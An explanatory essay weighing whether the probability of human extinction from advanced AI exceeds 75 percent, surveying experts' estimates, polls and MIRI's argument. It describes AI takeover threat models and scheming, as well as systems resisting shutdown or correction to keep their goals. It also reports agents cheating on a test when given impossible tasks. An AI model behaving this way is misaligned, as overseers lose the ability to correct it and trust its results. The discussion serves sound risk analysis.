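# Is the probability of human extinction from advanced AI above 75 percent? The arguments for and against

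## What "doom" means and what the percentage measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once had to do by thinking. Most of the argument about its dangers concerns systems more capable than any in use today. Researchers loosely call a system advanced AI when it matches people across most kinds of mental work (the more formal name is artificial general intelligence, or AGI). They call it superintelligence when it greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work, including scientific discovery and political strategy. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

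Whether such a machine would be safe depends on its aims, which developers control only indirectly. They train a large network on data, reward the outputs they prefer and then test how the finished system behaves, rather than writing its aims in code. The system can end up pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but could be far worse in one that plans better than people do, because almost any aim is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off. Such a system might behave well on purpose until it was free to act otherwise, a strategy known as scheming.

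In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effective control of the world against human wishes. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Estimates of the danger are therefore forecasts about systems that do not exist yet.

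### Where p(doom) came from

Those forecasts are usually called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was asking why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and one of his answers was that "Doom sells." For more than a decade, only AI researchers and forum regulars used the expression. It came into common use in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

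P(doom) usually means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The number is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence from which to count survivors. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

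This matters more for some figures than for others. A person who answers 10 or 40 percent may be doing little more than admitting ignorance. An answer above 75 percent puts the odds against survival at more than three to one, so it needs positive reasons and can't rest on ignorance alone.

### Four choices that change the figure

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people worried about AI should stop using the term, mainly because nobody can tell what a given number refers to. It might be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence does. Each version depends mostly on a different question, such as whether today's language models can ever become AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether aligning a superintelligence is hard. Two people who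 agree on all three questions can still quote different numbers if they have different versions in mind.

The largest of these ambiguities is which outcomes count as doom. In 2010 *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on LessWrong, separated the deaths of billions, human extinction and the loss of most of the future's value, and gave examples of one happening without another. A nuclear war could kill billions and leave survivors who rebuild. An eternal dystopia would destroy most of the future's value without killing everyone. With AI, the important case of this kind is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control over its future for good, whether or not people survive. Only some speakers count it as doom. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction "or similarly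 disastrous outcomes", which leaves readers to decide which outcomes are similar.

A comment under King's post gives an example of how people can misunderstand each other's estimates. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob says that his is 5 percent, meaning extinction, and that building AI is worth the risk. He privately thinks disempowerment is 95 percent likely but accepts that as a consequence of building AI. Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger of losing control, when he rates it higher than she does. If "doom" means only extinction, someone who expected AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully report a p(doom) near zero.

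People also differ on which causes of mass death they count in p(doom). Some count only a takeover by machines that escape control, while others also include a war or an act of terrorism that people carry out with weapons AI helped them make.

A longer time horizon can't lower the probability, since extinction by 2035 also counts as extinction by 2100. The difference between the two figures may be large. Someone who thinks that language models will never reach AGI, but that whatever does reach it will be very hard to align, can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

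A third choice is whether to assume that superintelligence arrives. A conditional estimate assumes something of this sort first; an unconditional one assumes nothing. If superintelligence is the only road to catastrophe, the two are related by a multiplication:

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom, if someone builds it)

A person who puts the second factor at 90 percent and the first, for this century, at 60 percent has an unconditional estimate of 54 percent. Either figure would be an honest answer to a question about p(doom), but only the 90 percent figure is above 75 percent. Some people quote the risk under other assumptions, such as that governments do nothing or that companies keep using present methods. These assumptions raise the estimate because they exclude ways in which things might go right.

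Last, a speaker may or may not have adjusted for what other people think. Someone who finds the arguments alarming may form an estimate from them, then lower it because equally informed colleagues are calmer, which suggests a possible error. Forecasters often call the first estimate an inside view and the second an all-things-considered view. The adjustment is sensible for deciding how to act, but it causes problems when someone averages the published figures, because a scientist who has already moved towards the consensus is then counted as independent evidence for it.

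King recommended naming the exact event instead of using the term. That is good advice, but the existing numbers still have some value. Two people who answer 0.1 percent and 90 percent very probably disagree about the world, whatever each means by doom. A gap between 30 and 60 percent, however, may come from definitions alone. The clearest example is a single person who answered several versions of the question at once.

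### Paul Christiano's several answers

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is usually associated with a figure of 50 percent. In April 2023, he published a list that gives separate probabilities for more specific outcomes.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
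| **AI takeover, total** | **22%** |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, total** | **20%** |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during the rapid change | 15% |
| **Humanity's future irreversibly botched within ten years of powerful AI, total** | **46%** |

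The 46 percent is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for everything else, including permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and a civilisation that drives itself mad. Takeover and mass death overlap by 11 points, so adding their totals would count those points twice. The forecast period begins when powerful AI arrives, not on a calendar date, and by powerful AI Christiano meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

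Christiano's 20 percent is his probability that most humans die, and he told readers that by "most" he meant more than half. His probability that everyone dies could therefore be no higher than 20 percent and may have been much lower. His estimates took into account people's efforts to prevent the worst outcomes. When readers asked about a world where nobody made such efforts, he raised the chance of takeover by human-built systems from 15 percent to about 50. If nobody ever made them, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90 percent likely, though he doubted that this scenario was fully coherent.

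In one post and his replies to its readers, Christiano gave answers from 7 to 90 percent without changing his mind. A newspaper could have quoted the lowest as evidence that experts are calm or the highest as evidence that they despair. Christiano also warned against reading much into any of these figures. He said that he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant digit.

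According to Axios, Christiano wrote in September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. This estimate assumes that alignment does not improve enough, so it can't be compared directly with his earlier 22 percent. Someone could hold it and still think takeover unlikely overall, if they expected better alignment or a decision not to build superintelligence. Christiano's statement doesn't include a probability for either.

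### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given two sincere estimates, one based on his own view of the arguments and one adjusted for his peers' opinions. In a public question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent, but didn't usually say so because other people think it is less. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20 percent.

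Hinton's lower range, 10 to 20 percent, is the one that was widely repeated, but reports differ on what it measures. Fortune, reporting an interview that Hinton gave to CBS, describes it as the chance that AI will take over. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next three decades. Hinton may have answered different questions on different occasions, or reporters may have added an outcome and a date that he left open. Either way, the range alone doesn't show which meaning he intended. His higher figure, "more than 50 percent," could mean 55 or 80, so it neither supports an estimate above 75 percent nor rules one out.

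### What a figure above 75 percent requires

Doom can be read strictly, as AI causing the death of every human being, or broadly, as either extinction or permanent disempowerment. The broad reading includes some worlds that many people would not consider as bad as extinction, such as one in which AI systems govern and humans live in comfort. Christiano thought a takeover would be pretty bad in expectation but might not be an objectively terrible future. His estimates add up to 31 percent on the broad reading (22 for takeover plus 9 for deaths without it) and at most 20 percent on the strict one. The remaining 15 points in his total cover other kinds of disaster.

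With a generous deadline of the end of this century, someone who puts doom above 75 percent on the broad reading must be confident that developers will build AI capable of taking control and that humanity will then lose control for good. If the first is as likely as the second would be once the first has happened, each needs a probability of about 87 percent, since 0.87 × 0.87 is just over 0.75. The strict reading also requires the loss of control to end in everyone's death, which raises the figure to about 91 percent for each of the three. Deaths from human misuse of AI could supply part of the total and lower these thresholds a little. An estimate conditional on someone building superintelligence leaves out the first belief, so a person can put that estimate above 75 percent and still expect humanity to survive, because they expect nobody to build it.

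## Who gives which estimate

Published estimates of p(doom) run from zero to 99.999999 percent. Some come from individuals in interviews or posts, and others from surveys in which many people answered the same question. An individual's figure doesn't show how many others agree. Surveys give a better idea of that, but their results depend heavily on whom the organisers invited and how they worded the question.

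### Estimates by individuals

The table lists well-known estimates, highest first. A dash means that the figure usually circulates without that detail.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | – | – | Within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 95% | – | – | – |
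| Max Tegmark, physicist | Above 90% | Apr 2025 | Loss of control of Earth | If the race to AGI continues |
| Connor Leahy, co-founder of the research group EleutherAI | 90% or more | Nov 2024 | – | – |
| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | 85% | Nov 2024 | – | – |
| David Duvenaud, computer scientist, formerly at Anthropic | 85% | Apr 2025 | – | – |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% | Dec 2023 | – | – |
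| David Krueger, machine learning professor | 75% | – | – | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project | 70–80% | Apr 2025 | – | – |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | 70% | Sep 2025 | – | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | Oct 2026 | – | If someone builds superintelligence |
| Alex Turner, formerly at Google DeepMind | 33% | Oct 2026 | Extinction | Within 10 years |
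| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Sep 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | – |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | Jul 2023 | "Catastrophic" | – |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Above 10% | Sep 2026 | Extinction | Within 10 years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Sep 2026 | Extinction | – |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | Apr 2024 | Humanity wiped out | – |
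| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | Jun 2024 | – | – |

Seven of these people give estimates above 75 percent, and none of their dated figures is more recent than April 2025. Hendrycks gave his three years ago, after raising it from about 20 percent over the previous two years, so he may well have changed his estimate again since.

The seven were not all estimating the same thing. Tegmark's figure is the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control. It assumes that the race continues, and people could lose control without anyone dying. The title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains both a condition and an outcome, but people usually quote his 95 percent without either. Critch gave his number in a debate about whether AI would cause extinction quickly or slowly. Duvenaud has written about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence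 as AI takes over their work, and an estimate based on that worry may include futures in which people survive. So fewer than seven may put the unconditional probability of extinction above 75 percent.

Krueger, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz give estimates at or near 75 percent. Mowshowitz's 70 percent differs from 76 percent by less than Christiano said his own estimates vary from day to day, so treating these three as opponents of the seven would be a mistake.

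Most of the figures from 10 to 50 percent come from current or former employees of the companies building the most capable systems. Some of these figures are only lower bounds. Hubinger said "over 10 percent", and Nanda said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both statements are compatible with a much larger number, although someone who believed 80 percent would be unlikely to put it that way. Hubinger's figure also covers only extinction within the next decade, so he could consistently hold a far higher figure for permanent disempowerment by 2100.

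Turner's one-in-three estimate also covers only a decade. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he gave it at a summit in October while urging companies to slow their largest training runs, and that he added, "It depends on what we do next." If a one-in-three risk recurred every decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 95 percent. But the danger may be concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence, in which case the risk for the century would be little higher than for the decade.

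Bengio, by contrast, partly explained how he reached 20 percent. He estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people deliberately misusing it, would then act against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so he either rounded down or allowed for something else.

LeCun, at the bottom of the table, has said that AI is less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid is. The software engineer Grady Booch, who also answers roughly zero, compared the risk to all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. Both claim that the scenario is hardly worth assigning a probability, a stronger position than thinking the danger is small but worth some effort to reduce.

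Lists of these estimates can be outdated or misleading. The range of 5 to 50 percent still attributed to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes from a 2011 question-and-answer post. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover, in one near-term scenario, below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Lists often present this as his own estimate of "10–90%".

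### How the figures reached the public

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said many executives and senior researchers choose milder words in the press "to sound sensible".

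The thread drew more than 110 million views, Axios reports, and it spread much further after Hubinger backed it. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the probability at over 10 percent and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Other staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then issued their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His tone had changed since his 2023 estimates, but he attached no number to this warning.

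Many people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Company staff have a motive to exaggerate the danger if fear helps to sell AI, but if Coxon is right about what executives say in private, executives understate it in public. Extreme views may also be underrepresented among staff, because someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may refuse to work at such a company, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to join its alignment team. Staff statements are good evidence that people close to the technology take extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it is. None of the autumn 2026 figures in the table is above 50 percent.

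### Surveys of safety specialists

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people (15 percent) answered 70 percent or more.

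The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include other causes of disaster. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and attributed most of the risk to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The group's median for extinction caused by AI would presumably be below 25 percent, perhaps far below.

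Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates would account for only about 6 percent (the square of the correlation) of the variation in the answers. These specialists disagree mainly about what happens once AGI exists.

Another group of specialists gave answers that sound more alarming but concern much smaller disasters. In late 2025 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes 272 participants from 37 countries, who assessed 24 categories of risk for a five-year period. They judged that 18 of the 24 had a greater than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if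 nobody took further precautions. With reasonable and cost-effective precautions, five categories remained above 10 percent.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a financial crisis could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The categories overlap, and the researchers warned readers not to combine the probabilities into one total. The study is useful evidence that specialists expect serious trouble soon, but it does not estimate the probability of extinction.

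### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimates for the wider field come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract only people worried about AI. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The researchers gave some respondents one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

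| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave high answers. In the bottom row, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more probable. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, changing a few words in the question changes even the median by a factor of two.

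For a separate question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction given as the example, was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. One respondent in ten gave these outcomes at least 25 percent.

These results are now historical. The same researchers expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took about three. Because they misjudged the speed of progress so badly, they may also have changed their minds about the danger, though faster progress does not by itself show in which direction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as coming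 soon.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London deliberately did not ask for probabilities, arguing that such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name in their own words the one thing that most worried them, and only 3 percent prioritized existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 percent saw more risks. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

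The UCL result of 3 percent is consistent with the earlier median of 5 percent, because a researcher can put extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL result is evidence about researchers' priorities, and it does not show that 97 percent of them consider the risk of extinction negligible.

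A newer survey suggests that unease has grown. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 percent told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent said faster progress would. The questions differed, so comparing the results gives only a rough measure of change. Wanting to slow down also doesn't imply a very high p(doom), because a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough.

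### Who answers, and what they hear in the question

Critics have attacked the AI Impacts survey more than any other. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, says he declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction included no explanation of how AI would cause it. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should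 establish whether researchers take existential risk seriously, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary.

Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair, but it doesn't explain the headline figures, because the three extinction questions did not ask anyone to assume human-level AI. The question that did ask respondents to assume it produced a lower mean, 9 percent, possibly because they had to divide 100 percent among good and bad outcomes. His broader complaint, that most respondents answer without careful risk analysis, is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other rare events.

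The choice of respondents can raise or lower the average. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suggested that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that willingness to answer had skewed the results and found no large effect.

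The summit had a similar problem. People who think that AGI is far away, or that present harms such as discrimination matter more, rarely become leaders in existential risk, so the sample leans towards people who are worried. But one critic argued that the guests came mostly from a single circle within AI safety. Another said that such a sample can miss circles such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI, which include some of the most pessimistic people in the field. Including more people from those two groups would have raised the average estimate.

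Self-selection can have a very large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Part of the difference may be because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and because two years of rapid progress had passed. The rest probably reflects who chose to attend.

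*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Perhaps the less worried experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. Or people who find the arguments plausible may be more likely to study them, while others hear a summary, find it unconvincing and return to their work. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

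### How many people are above 75 percent

In these surveys, no group had a majority who put the probability above 75 percent. Even in the Harvard audience, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, so at least half answered 60 or below. At the summit, nine of 59 specialists answered 70 percent or more, so at most about 15 percent were above 75.

Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, one in ten gave a probability of 25 percent or more to outcomes as bad as extinction, so the share above 75 percent on that question was smaller still. Answers to the direct extinction questions were higher. The mean answer to the most widely asked version was 16.2 percent, which is only possible if fewer than 22 percent of respondents answered 75 percent or more. The true share must have been lower than that, because half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more. In the UCL survey, only 3 percent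 named existential risk as their main worry, and someone who thought AI would probably end humanity would very likely have named it.

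## The case for more than 75 percent

Few specialists put the probability above 75 percent, but those who do have explained their reasons at length. The most complete statement of their case is *The Problem* (2024), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the same case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

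MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present understanding or methods. Its research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. This estimate is not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it includes MIRI's belief that somebody will unless governments step in. Someone who accepted exactly 90 percent, but thought there was a one-in-five chance that governments would act and prevent the disaster, would have an unconditional estimate of 72 percent.

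The argument has six steps. Only some of them depend on superintelligence arriving, or on developers still using present methods when it does.

| Step | What the step assumes |
|---|---|
| AI will not stop improving at human ability | Companies go on developing AI |
| Very capable AI will pursue goals | People want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks |
| Its goals will differ from those its developers intended | **Developers use present methods** |
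| Almost any goal gives it reason to gain resources and resist shutdown | The AI plans ahead, and developers failed to give it a safer goal |
| It would win a conflict with humanity | **Someone builds superintelligence** |
| Safety methods must work on the first system able to take over | **Someone builds such a system**; present methods make failure likely |

### Beyond human ability

Human ability is not a natural stopping point for a machine. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can make a computer larger by adding chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be. AI can also help design better AI, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

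MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

Go is a convenient example, because chess programs took about thirty years to get from amateur to world-champion level. When MIRI posted its essay on LessWrong in 2025, several AI safety researchers accepted that there was no ceiling but objected that the essay assumed a very fast rise. One of them thought that three years with AI at roughly human level would make a takeover about three times less likely, since people could use those systems to prepare. That would reduce a 90 percent estimate to 30 percent. The absence of a ceiling is fairly secure, but the very high estimates also depend on AI moving quickly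 from human level to far beyond it, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### Whether AI wants anything

By MIRI's definition, a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition, since it finds moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does. Long tasks in the real world keep producing unforeseen obstacles, and a system can finish such tasks only if it finds a way round each obstacle. MIRI concludes that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Companies that succeed in building AI for large projects will therefore get goal-directed AI whether they intend to or not.

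In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, used to make the same objection. In a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill people, and that it was far from clear that AI had any. Gowers suspects the recording never appeared because he offered little beyond what he calls layer-1 arguments, which occur to people when they first consider a subject and which specialists answered long ago.

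By the time Gowers published *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) in October, he had changed his mind about wants. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, sets out the reasoning in the essay as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to)

Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%". He uses "want" to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", as when people say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. A system acquires this behaviour through training. His main evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test whose designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Developers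 had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that the agents had improvised.

The episode is good evidence for the thin kind of want. The agents kept working towards an outcome through obstacles their designers had not planned, which is what MIRI means by pursuing a goal. But the outcome was a better test result, and the episode doesn't settle the second factor in the product. In MIRI's account, people would die as a side effect of something else, not because AI desired their death, so the second factor has to be read as the probability that people could not survive if an AI fully carried out its aims.

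Gowers's reaction is fairly good evidence of how the book strikes an intelligent outsider, though he was not perfectly neutral. Before reading it, he had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman was founding. He had also avoided the subject for years, partly because he feared it would give him moral duties he didn't want. He finished the book within 24 hours and thought it was better than the reviews had led him to expect. It helped convince him that the easy dismissals of the risk fail, but not that extinction is likely. He wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk.

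### Why training might produce the wrong goals

If AI has goals, the danger depends on what they are, and developers control them only indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on their book's website, that engineers set up a simple procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts a hundred billion or more numbers a little at a time to improve the system's output. The result mostly works, but no engineer chose it or fully understands it.

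Researchers divide the resulting problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal. The worry that AI will take a wish too literally is about outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a goal they have chosen. They can reward good behaviour, but many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training. A tiger can learn not to eat its trainer because it connects attacking with being whipped, without caring whether the trainer lives. The lesson may fail if the tiger gets hungry enough, or if it is clever enough to see that killing the trainer would stop the whipping.

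In *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares wrote that minds that people grow will not care about what people train them to care about. He expects them to care instead about various things that happened to correlate with the training signal, and he expects none of these to be things people value.

The main support for this claim is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed more copies of their genes to later generations. It gave people tastes for sugar, fat and sex, which led to more surviving children in the conditions of the time, rather than a desire to spread their genes. Once people were clever enough to change those conditions, they invented sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy those tastes without helping to spread genes. They also worked out what natural selection had favoured, but the discovery didn't make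 them care about it. In the analogy, training corresponds to natural selection, and the options open to a superintelligence correspond to modern technology. Goals that gave good results in training could give terrible ones once the system has the power to satisfy them in ways that nobody anticipated.

The most serious objection is that training is far more directed than natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a LessWrong response to the book, compares training to breeding animals for a purpose. A dog breeder knows what temperament is wanted, watches for its absence and chooses the next generation accordingly. Nobody was trying to make early humans care about their genes, and nobody could step in when they began to lose interest in reproducing. Christiano had made a similar point in 2022. He thought that if careful people kept breeding an intelligent species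 for friendliness, the process might well not break down until the species was very far more capable than humans are now.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human being into about 750 megabytes of DNA and could add only a handful of bits each generation, so it had no room for a complete guide to when lying helps. Since our ancestors needed to look honest long before they were clever enough to lie safely, the simplest solution was sometimes to make people who really cared about honesty. Gradient descent has room for an enormous variety of patterns in the billions or trillions of numbers it adjusts after every batch of text. It can store how a loyal friend talks without having to produce loyalty,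 just as an AI can learn to predict what drunk people will write without getting drunk.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects human kindness to emerge from training on human writing. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with breeding, which concerns supervision. Developers who notice a bad habit can train against it, which natural selection could not do. The best defense of the argument is that breeders can select only for what they can see. If dogs understood the purpose of a kennel inspection, a breeder would end up selecting for good behavior during inspections. Experiments can partly settle how often developers would be deceived in this way, but the results so far are mixed.

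In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, critics at the AI company Mechanize object that the book relies on an analogy instead of evidence. Mechanize's business is automating work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has some force. Human evolution proves that a powerful optimisation process can produce minds with aims unlike its target. But one case doesn't show how often this happens, and defending a number such as 90 percent requires some idea of that.

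### From wrong goals to conflict

A wrong goal may not sound dangerous. In MIRI's example, a very capable system aims only to move a ball up a hill. If people switch it off or give it a different aim, the ball stays at the bottom, so the system has a reason to resist both. It also has a reason to acquire more energy, money and computing power, because they would make success more certain. It would have these reasons without hating people or having an instinct for survival, and the same reasons would apply if its aim were to prove theorems or manufacture paper clips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

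Resistance to correction affects the estimate most. Software companies normally release a product, find its faults and repair them. This approach fails if a capable system has the wrong goal and a reason to keep it, because the system would resist the repair.

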